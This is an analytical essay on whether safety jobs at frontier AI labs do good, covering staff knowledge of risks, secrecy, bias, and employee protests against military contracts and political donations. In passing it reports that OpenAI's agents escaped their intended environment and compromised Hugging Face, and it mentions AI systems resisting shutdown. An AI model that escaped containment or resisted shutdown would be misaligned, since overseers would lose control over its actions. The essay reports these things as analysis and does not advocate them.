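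The history of AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do, supports both sides. Redwood Research, a non-profit, pioneered it, which shows that important safety ideas can come from outside the labs. But researchers inside the labs then had to adopt it.

Replaceability makes safety jobs look less valuable too. Many more people want to join the labs' safety teams than the teams can hire. If the runner-up would do 90 percent as much good, the person who takes the job adds only the remaining 10 percent, and might do more at an organisation that struggles to recruit.

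### Putting numbers on the dispute

Two commenters on an online forum tried to work out when a safety job does more harm than good. One supposed that the labs have a 20 percent chance of making superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, safe, and thought it would be extraordinary for a recruit to raise this to 20.01 percent. The other supposed that non-profit researchers would have an 80 percent chance of solving the problem if they had enough time, and argued that joining a lab would then do net harm if it sped up AI enough to lower the non-profits' chance by at least 0.0025 percentage points.

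This threshold follows if the two efforts are independent and success by either is enough. Let *p* be the labs' chance of success and *q* the non-profits'. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The recruit's contribution to the lab matters only if the non-profits fail, so a small gain Δ*p* is worth Δ*p*(1 − *q*). A small loss Δ*q* to the non-profits matters only if the labs fail, so it costs Δ*q*(1 − *p*). The gain and the loss are equal when

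Δ*q* = Δ*p* × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 0.01 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0025 percentage points.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, the labs' chance starts at 20 percent and the recruit raises it by 0.01 percentage points.

| What has to succeed | Non-profits' chance | Loss at which joining does net harm (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Either effort | 95% | 0.0006 |
| Either effort | 80% | 0.0025 |
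| Either effort | 20% | 0.01 |
| Both efforts | 80% | 0.04 |

The more likely the non-profits are to succeed, the less a safety recruit adds at a lab, and the more easily joining does net harm. In the last row, non-profits discover the solution and a lab has to apply it. Joining can then be worthwhile even if it damages the non-profits' chances sixteen times as much as in the original example.

The original calculation also assumes that the non-profits could still succeed after the labs had failed. Many critics think that one failure would kill everyone. If so, the non-profits' 80 percent chance of success matters only if governments or the labs themselves delay superintelligence until the problem is solved. If the chance of such a delay is 10 percent, the recruit improves the outcome only in the other 90 percent of cases, which raises the overall chance of success by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 percentage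 points. Each percentage point drop in the chance of a delay lowers the overall chance of success by 0.6 points, because success is 80 percent likely with a delay and 20 percent likely without one. Joining therefore does net harm if it lowers the chance of a delay by more than 0.015 points.

The original threshold is easier to judge as an amount of time. If the non-profits would lose 10 percentage points by having a year less, a loss of 0.0025 points corresponds to about two hours. An engineer who brings superintelligence forward by nine hours is well over the threshold. A safety researcher who brings it forward by a tenth as much, a little under an hour, is below it.

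But the assumed benefit of 0.01 points may be too high. At that rate, 500 safety researchers would raise the labs' chance of success by five points, which is hard to believe if, as the critics say, most of their work doesn't address the main problem. If each adds only a tenth as much, the limit falls to about 13 minutes, and the same safety researcher does net harm. Nobody has measured how much one researcher adds to safety or to speed precisely enough to tell whether a real job is above or below the limit.

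## How well staff understand the risks of their work

On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, how much blame a lab's employees deserve for a dangerous model depends partly on how well they understand the danger. An employee with a full understanding would:

1. know what the lab's models can do and how they misbehave;
2. know the arguments about how AI could cause a disaster;
3. know what the company has decided, such as when it will release a model and with which safeguards;
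4. judge all of this without bias.

A person can understand some aspects of the risks and not others. For example, an engineer might test whether a lab's newest model can break into computer networks. The engineer has watched it succeed many times and knows its abilities better than almost anyone, but has never read an argument about why an AI system might resist a shutdown and doesn't know that executives plan to release the model next month. A colleague on the policy team knows the arguments and the release date but has never seen the test results. Both hold equity that would lose value if the lab delayed the release, so neither is well placed to judge impartially whether it should.

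### Lab researchers and academics

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Such AI could be especially dangerous because each model might help build a better one faster than people could check the results. The interviewees included seven current and four former frontier lab researchers, and nine academics.

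Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how close it was. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to it, while the academics more often expected major obstacles, such as getting AI to come up with original ideas. All the researchers at frontier labs had thought about these scenarios and said they discussed them regularly at work, with their managers' encouragement. Many of the academics had given them little thought, and one said that raising the subject could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

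These interviews suggest that lab researchers know the arguments about disaster better than academics do, but they can't show how many people in either group know them, because Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited. They found ten of the participants through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and a typical lab engineer may know less about the arguments than someone in that network. They found another seven because those people had written papers on topics such as self-improving AI, and a typical academic probably knows less than they do.

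*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by more than 1,300 lab employees, warned that AI development could outrun control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have at least 15,000 employees, so fewer than one in ten signed. The signatories presumably know the argument. Other employees may know it too but disagree with it, or may not want to sign a public statement.

According to TechSpot, Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. This is one person's impression, published when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but it is a useful reminder that someone can repeat an argument accurately without letting it affect what they do.

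### Surveys of AI researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure familiarity with the arguments directly. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew several technical terms, including four from AI safety:

| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well |
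|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% |

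People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Only 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it.

There are reasons to doubt that learning about AI safety makes people more worried about catastrophic risks. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate these risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People may also read about safety because they are already worried. And when Field randomly assigned respondents to read either a short warning about powerful technology or an ordinary news article, their opinions barely changed, though a short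 text is a poor substitute for years of study.

A person can also understand an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, more than twice as many as knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. The survey is weak evidence about lab staff in particular, because only about 16 percent of respondents (at most 18 people) worked in industry, and not necessarily at frontier labs.

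*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. Only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, as their top worry. Malicious use, misinformation and lost jobs all came up more often. About 87 percent thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks.

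By contrast, the typical respondent to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts put a 5 percent chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly bad (Fortune, 2026). The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities, arguing that the numbers hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

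In a mid-2024 survey of AI researchers, those at companies were more likely than the rest to think that the public worries too much about AI. They may have underestimated the danger or known more about the technology. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 percent, compared with 4 percent elsewhere), which doesn't fit the idea that they simply believe their employers' publicity. But at least 77 percent of the sample worked at universities or research organisations, and opinions may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

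Surveys can measure what researchers believe about the risk from AI more easily than whether they are right. Gioino's *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. They have legal reasons to be careful, but nobody else has a reliable figure either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that people inside a lab can use such a number to express enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as a safety alarm.

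### What secrecy hides from staff

There is less evidence about whether employees know what their own company has decided. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report wrongdoing in the industry, interviewed current and former frontier-lab insiders. Its *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal system for reporting concerns. It gives no numbers, and AIWI was campaigning for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on the system, which would discourage people from finding out how it works.

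Labs also limit what employees know about one another's work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI restricted access to sensitive algorithms and new products, a practice called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in 2023 that Anthropic limited knowledge of its most valuable compute-saving methods to a few people.

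These rules help stop leaks and theft, but they can also keep safety staff from spotting a problem early. If a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, a safety researcher outside the project can't object until someone tells them about it.

Senior people don't always know more than the staff below them. Helen Toner, one of OpenAI's directors when ChatGPT came out, later said that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter, though the staff who built it obviously knew. Former colleagues can't always tell staff what they need to know either. 80,000 Hours notes that people who signed OpenAI's agreements not to criticise the company could not acknowledge that the agreements existed, so a current employee could not learn from them what leaving would involve.

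Staff can underestimate a danger when knowledge about it is divided among teams. Suppose a lab's staff initially think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. Three teams run independent tests, each of which gives a warning for 60 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones. A warning is therefore three times as likely if the model is dangerous. If all three tests give warnings, a team that sees only its own result should raise its estimate from 10 to 25 percent, while someone who sees all three should raise it to 75 percent. Each team can reason correctly and still be far less worried than it would be if it had all the results.

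The same thing can happen without secrecy rules if people keep their doubts to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of "AI workers" in a survey had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted and 40 percent fear of losing equity or vesting. This is weak evidence about frontier labs, because a marketing agency ran the survey, it was not limited to those companies, and a concern about accuracy might be trivial. Still, if even a fraction of lab staff behave this way, an employee could conclude that nobody in a meeting is worried when several people are.

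### Pay, colleagues and self-selection

Knowing all the facts doesn't guarantee good judgement, because people tend to interpret evidence in ways that suit them. In a 1995 experiment, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn money by accurately guessing what a judge would award. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $19,000 higher than the defendants' when students knew their roles before reading the file, and about $7,000 higher when they learned their roles afterwards.

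An employee who studies AI risk after accepting equity is like the students who already knew their side. Wishful thinking is easier for the employee, whose financial interest is much larger and whose evidence about AI disasters is vaguer than a legal file. But unlike the students, who were playing a part in a dispute, the employee could die in the disaster and so has a strong reason to want the truth.

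Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees may come to take the risks less seriously simply because their colleagues do. 80,000 Hours thinks employees are unlikely to reverse their views completely, since staff at the leading labs are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, and notes that colleagues might also change someone's mind with good arguments.

Opinions at labs can differ from opinions elsewhere even if nobody changes their mind. Several people told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in the technology often leave academia for frontier labs. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 qualified researchers expect AI to transform the world soon. If 30 percent of these believers and 5 percent of the other 8,000 join a lab, the labs hire 600 believers and 400 others. Believers then make up 60 percent of researchers at the labs but about 16 percent of those outside. The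 labs' interview questions about mission would widen the gap.

Self-selection can lead staff to overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it. People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to see both enormous benefits and enormous risks, and that belief makes their work feel historic. A safety researcher's job depends on there being a danger to study. Some sceptics in the interviews said that labs also have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their models can do. Academics have their own reasons to play down the danger. Those interviewed described a culture that rewards criticism, and one lab researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

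A lab employee can also overestimate the danger of AI in general while underestimating the danger of their own company's models, a combination that the mission argument encourages. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as believing that "no one else will act responsibly". In February 2026 Axios reported that most people at the AI companies were still confident they could steer the technology without damaging society.

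Coxon also said that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. Senior staff usually have more equity, so if Coxon is right, pay doesn't make everyone complacent. But a senior employee can tell colleagues that AI might kill everyone without losing anything. They might lose a great deal by concluding that the company's next model should wait, so bias is more likely to affect that judgment.

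### The case for trusting insiders

Lab researchers can reply that they expect rapid progress because they have seen it. They use new models before the public does. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remembered the arguments made two and four years earlier against expecting further progress, and that these "just turned out to be false". Outsiders may soon see even less of this progress. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer about how labs would handle models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep them for their own use and only a fifth expected a public release.

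Forecasts provide some evidence that AI specialists anticipate progress better than other forecasters do. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in the summer of 2025, so both groups had been too cautious. Lab staff underestimate progress too. Stephanie Chan of Google, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote in support of *Pacing the Frontier* that the speed of AI progress had been surprising "again and again".

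Insiders have also overestimated how fast AI would progress, so people who remember only the doubters' mistakes will overrate the insiders' record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, then working at Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later.

Staff can also be right about what AI can do but wrong about whether anyone can control it. OpenAI's staff presumably knew their own AI agents better than any outsider did. But in 2026 the agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

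O'Donovan and colleagues give a different reason to listen to insiders. They cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, because insiders see its problems first. O'Donovan's team thinks its own survey supports this, though most of the respondents worked at universities. The lab researchers in the interviews don't fit the pattern well, since most saw a clear path to automated AI research.

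### Evidence that would settle the question

If lab staff expect faster progress than academics do, they may have better insight into the technology, or people who already expected faster progress may be more likely to join labs. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right. A better survey would follow the same people over time, asking researchers for their views when they receive an offer from a lab and again a year later, whether or not they accepted. If the gap between those who joined and those who declined was the same both times, self-selection would explain it. If the gap grew, something about the job probably changed people's minds.

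Staff may disagree with outside experts about risk because they have better information or because they have different incentives. To find out which, a lab could let independent experts with no equity use its unreleased models and read its test results. If the experts came to agree with the staff, the staff's beliefs would probably rest on better information. If the two groups still disagreed widely, pay or pressure from colleagues would be a more likely cause.

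Another test is whether employees' estimates of the risk rise after they sell their shares, which would probably mean that their equity had been affecting their judgement. But people who are already worried may be more eager to sell, so the cleanest comparison would be between estimates made before and after a lock-up ends for everyone at the same time.

Staff could also make checkable predictions, such as how likely the next model is to deceive its testers. Nobody can test forecasts of extinction this way, but a group that keeps underestimating smaller failures would deserve less trust in its forecasts of larger ones.

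No published survey has tested what a representative sample of a frontier lab's technical staff know. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a survey that asked companies 34 questions about their policies and practices, so the answers describe what a company has done rather than what its employees understand. AIWI and Coventry University have invited staff at six labs to take an anonymous survey about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure, but it doesn't test knowledge of the models or of the arguments about risk. Anonymity makes it hard to confirm that respondents work at a lab, so AIWI includes questions about details that only insiders should know.

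Some companies may resist surveys of their staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees about internal whistleblowing channels. A willing lab could get much better data, because it already has a complete list of its staff. It could ask an outside university to collect the answers, so that managers never learn who said what. The questions could be factual, such as what the last test for dangerous abilities found, which safeguards the next model will have, and who has the power to stop its release.

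## How far staff can change what their company does

Staff who object to a lab's plans can try to change the lab from inside, for instance by arguing with a manager or signing a petition, or they can leave, often for a competitor. The economist Albert Hirschman called the first response voice and the second exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organisation gets worse.

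Hirschman thought that exit (leaving) could both strengthen and weaken voice (speaking up). Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most are often the first to go, and the organisation loses its best critics. One of his examples was Nigeria's state railway, which kept giving poor service after its most demanding customers had switched to trucks. OpenAI may have lost critics in the same way when the founders of Anthropic left.

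### Why staff have bargaining power

A company can ignore one unhappy researcher more easily than 40. Suppose a lab expects a contract to bring in $100 million of profit, and losing one researcher would cost it $10 million. It will sign the contract even if the researcher is certain to resign. Now suppose 40 researchers threaten to resign. Losing them all would cost $500 million, more than 40 times as much as losing one, because nobody would be left to train their replacements. The lab should give up the contract if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that they would all leave (0.2 × $500 million = $100 million).

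A threat to leave is more believable from frontier researchers than from most workers. Few people could replace them, rivals are eager to hire them, and California law lets them move within days. Unvested equity and temporary visas make the threat less believable, though a rival can offer to make up the lost equity.

Each person also needs to know that others will act, since someone who resigns alone gives up their job and may change nothing. A public letter helps by showing employees how many of their colleagues agree. But most staff letters don't threaten resignation, so executives have to guess how many signatories would leave.

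### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

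The protest probably mattered, but Google had fairly little to lose by giving way. The contract was reportedly worth only $9 million at first, although leaked emails suggested that the company's sales staff hoped for much more. Google was also getting bad publicity.

The staff changed what Google did for about seven years, but they did not stop the Pentagon from getting the technology. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles.

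### The letter that helped restore Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff explicitly threatened to leave in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors bring Altman back and then resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days of being dismissed, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

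Microsoft's promise made the threat believable, because it removed much of the risk of leaving. But Microsoft and other investors were also pressing the board themselves. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere. It is hard to say whether the staff would have won without Microsoft's support.

Many signatories also had a financial stake in the result. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Some later told reporters they had felt pressure to sign and had not wanted to work for Microsoft. Others may have thought the board was wrong, since it never fully explained its decision. It isn't clear from the letter how many people signed for each reason.

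OpenAI's board was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of investors' profits, so the biggest success of staff pressure at a frontier lab weakened one of the main restraints on that lab's management.

In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to intervene in OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control of the business. According to Fortune, the signatories argued that the plan would take away the officials' power to protect the public's interest in the company. Former employees can't threaten to resign, so they appealed to officials with legal power over the company. The next month OpenAI said that the non-profit would keep control. It said it had decided this after talks with those officials and with civic leaders, so the letter's effect is hard to isolate.

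### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in February 2026 to drop its limits on military use of Claude, employees of its competitors supported Anthropic. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The signatories wrote that the government's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

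The Decoder reported nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Nolan. Most came from Google, which accounted for almost 400 signatories when the total was just over 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Only about 1 or 2 percent of OpenAI's staff had therefore signed by that point, compared with more than 90 percent for the 2023 letter. More than 100 people working on AI at Google also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

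OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Altman told staff at a meeting the next week that they might think one military strike was good and another bad, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript that Techdirt quotes.

Protest had some effect at OpenAI. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). But customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so employees weren't solely responsible. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the published part of OpenAI's contract appeared to rule out certain kinds of domestic surveillance.

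Google's staff got less. In April, more than 560 of them asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, warning that people could use Google's models to do harm on classified networks without employees ever finding out. The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". The letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures, and Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Bullock found no guarantee against domestic surveillance in Google's contract like the one in OpenAI's.

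The protest was smaller than in 2018, which may explain part of the contrast. About 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company signed then, compared with about 0.5 percent of the roughly 190,000 it had at the end of 2025. Organising had also become harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal. Google also had more to lose by refusing, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the government had punished Anthropic.

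Anthropic's own employees may have had more influence than any of the letter-writers. Fortune (2026) observed during the talks that Dario Amodei could lose the trust of leading researchers if he gave in, because they had joined on Anthropic's promise to be responsible. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal. Executives may avoid a decision if they expect people to leave over it, even if nobody writes a letter. This influence is hard to observe. Amodei had publicly defended the limits and might have kept them whatever the staff thought.

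More than 30 employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, also supported it in court. They signed a brief against the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing that punishing the company would damage the whole American AI industry. In August a judge in California found that a parallel designation was retaliation for Anthropic's speech about AI safety, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

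By then, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. As with Maven, it could turn to other suppliers. A presidential memo in June had also required companies to get the government's approval before disabling or changing a model that the armed forces depend on. Staff who want to prevent a military use therefore have the best chance before their company signs a contract, but they may not know that it is negotiating one.

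### *Pacing the Frontier*

The July 2026 statement asked the American government, rather than any employer, to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These would include technical ways to monitor progress and agreements that let countries and companies slow down together. The signatories wanted a pause to be possible later, but did not ask anyone to pause immediately.

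The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The letter's website later listed 1,171, and the total has since passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

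*Pacing the Frontier* is poor evidence that staff can overrule executives, because many executives already agreed with it. Altman suggested on a podcast the same day that the industry might have to slow down. The week before, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face (ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). That incident probably did more than the letter to change the public debate.

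But a joint letter from employees of several labs can show each lab that its rivals face similar pressure, which a protest at one company can't do. This matters because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so its executives have a good reason to refuse to slow down even if they share their employees' fears. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who was by then at Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate.

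Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government. OpenAI moved in that direction in September, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) to work with other labs on voluntary standards. He wrote that the company would also push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Promising to discuss such standards is much easier for a company than slowing down, so the promise is weak evidence that the staff who signed will get what they asked for.

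### OpenAI's donations and its position on regulation

Some OpenAI staff say they have changed the company's politics. Their main target was Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, and the group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

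Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. On 1 June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports the message, which became public only in September.

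*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff, drawing on internal Slack messages. Brockman supported this account when he mentioned the effect on people at the company. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a victory.

Brockman may have had other reasons for his decision. He said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and the second donation was already late, because the group had expected it by the end of March. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a public backlash that made any link with the group embarrassing. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails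 Alliance. Publicity about these donations could not have caused his decision, because the news came out in July, about a month after his message.

Brockman's retreat also did little to weaken Leading the Future, which had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of the candidates it opposed, Alex Bores, lost a congressional primary in New York even though employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had donated to his campaign.

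Staff's effect on OpenAI's position on regulation could be more important. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. Two years later it backed an Illinois bill that required independent audits of AI developers, and in September 2026 it endorsed four California bills, including one to set up a system for independent safety assessments. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company towards supporting regulation. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. An OpenAI investor said that AI companies' leaders have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

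OpenAI's explanation is that AI became more powerful. A spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was healthy, but that the company's positions ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology". Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills after a recent jump in capabilities. The two explanations are hard to separate, because researchers see that jump first and often tell executives what it means.

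Political calculation could also explain the change. Congress was deadlocked, so OpenAI began promoting similar laws in several states, hoping they would become a national standard, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Curi's industry sources said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois approach by mid-July, before it disclosed that its models had escaped, so public alarm over that incident can't explain the whole change.

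The order of events inside the company would be better evidence. If researchers argued for a bill while executives still opposed it, and the executives then changed their minds without new test results or polling, staff pressure would be the most likely cause. Outsiders have seen too few of OpenAI's internal discussions to check this.

### What limits the influence of staff

Executives decide what most employees know. Google's staff could not organise against a contract they had not heard of, and secrecy rules at OpenAI can keep a researcher from learning about a colleague's project. Executives can also fire people. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and the dismissals may make others more cautious about sharing concerns.

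Staff also disagree with one another. Most employees of the leading labs did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and some may oppose any slowdown. An executive who gives in to the signatories could anger a larger group that wants to release models faster. The 2023 letter was effective partly because almost everyone at OpenAI signed it.

The number of signatures can understate or overstate a group's bargaining power, because some employees are much harder to replace than others. Ten people who know how to run the largest training jobs might be able to delay a model more than 500 people in sales could. Political donations are even more concentrated. Mission Local found that DeepMind employees had given at least $320,000 to federal races since January 2025, including $250,000 from one engineer. Such donations show what a few wealthy employees want, and most of their colleagues may want something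 different.

Staff may also use their power for themselves. A threat to leave could stop a dangerous release, but it could also win a pay rise or protect a share sale. Their equity can give them a reason to press for an early release. Even supporting a rival can serve their own interests. The Google and OpenAI employees who defended Anthropic in court would also suffer if the government could punish any lab that refused its terms. Their argument may still be right, but staff saying that they are acting in the public interest is weak evidence that this is their motive. Whether a small group of employees can legitimately have this much influence is a separate question.

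### When AI can do the research

Staff have bargaining power because a lab can't build its next model without them. Frontier labs are trying to reduce their dependence on staff. Lehane wrote that OpenAI aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision.

In the earlier example, the lab had to take the threat seriously because losing 40 researchers would cost it $500 million. If AI systems could do most of the researchers' work, the loss might fall to $50 million. The lab would then sign the $100 million contract even if it were certain that all 40 would leave.

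AI can weaken a walkout even if it does only part of the research. Suppose a lab has 100 equally skilled researchers and AI takes over 70 percent of their work. The lab now needs only 30 of them to keep up its old pace, so it can do that even if 60 walk out. In this simple case, a walkout slows the lab below its old pace only if the share of staff who leave is larger than the share of the work that AI does. At 95 percent automation, the lab could keep up its old pace even if 94 researchers left.

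In practice, a lab would probably use the spare time to attempt more ambitious projects, and a walkout would still delay those. Some people will have skills that neither AI nor their colleagues can replace. As long as AI makes researchers more productive without replacing them, each one may become more valuable, and their bargaining power could rise before it falls. If the lab dismissed 70 of its researchers instead of giving them new projects, it would depend heavily on the other 30, but it could keep the ones least likely to object.

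Ordinary engineers may lose their influence before leading researchers do. The former Google employee told Nolan that layoffs had already weakened staff, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher agreed that shrinking workforces had made it harder to repeat the Maven protest. Employees who expect to lose their jobs are less likely to risk them, so companies can benefit even if AI can't yet replace engineers.

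A loss of staff influence would matter beyond the workplace if staff refusal is one of the checks on a company. Someone who wants a lab to hide a dangerous test result or help a politician spy on opponents currently needs many employees to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or tell someone. A lab that can give the same instructions to AI systems needs far fewer people. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its published principles for Claude, which note that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed many people's help. It wants Claude to refuse to take part, much as a soldier or an employee might.

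A model's refusal can't fully replace an employee's, however. The company trains the model, so executives who disliked its refusals could order a new version without them. They would still need someone to retrain it, so human staff would keep some power until AI could do that too. A model can at most object, because it can't take its skills to a competitor unless its owner allows it.

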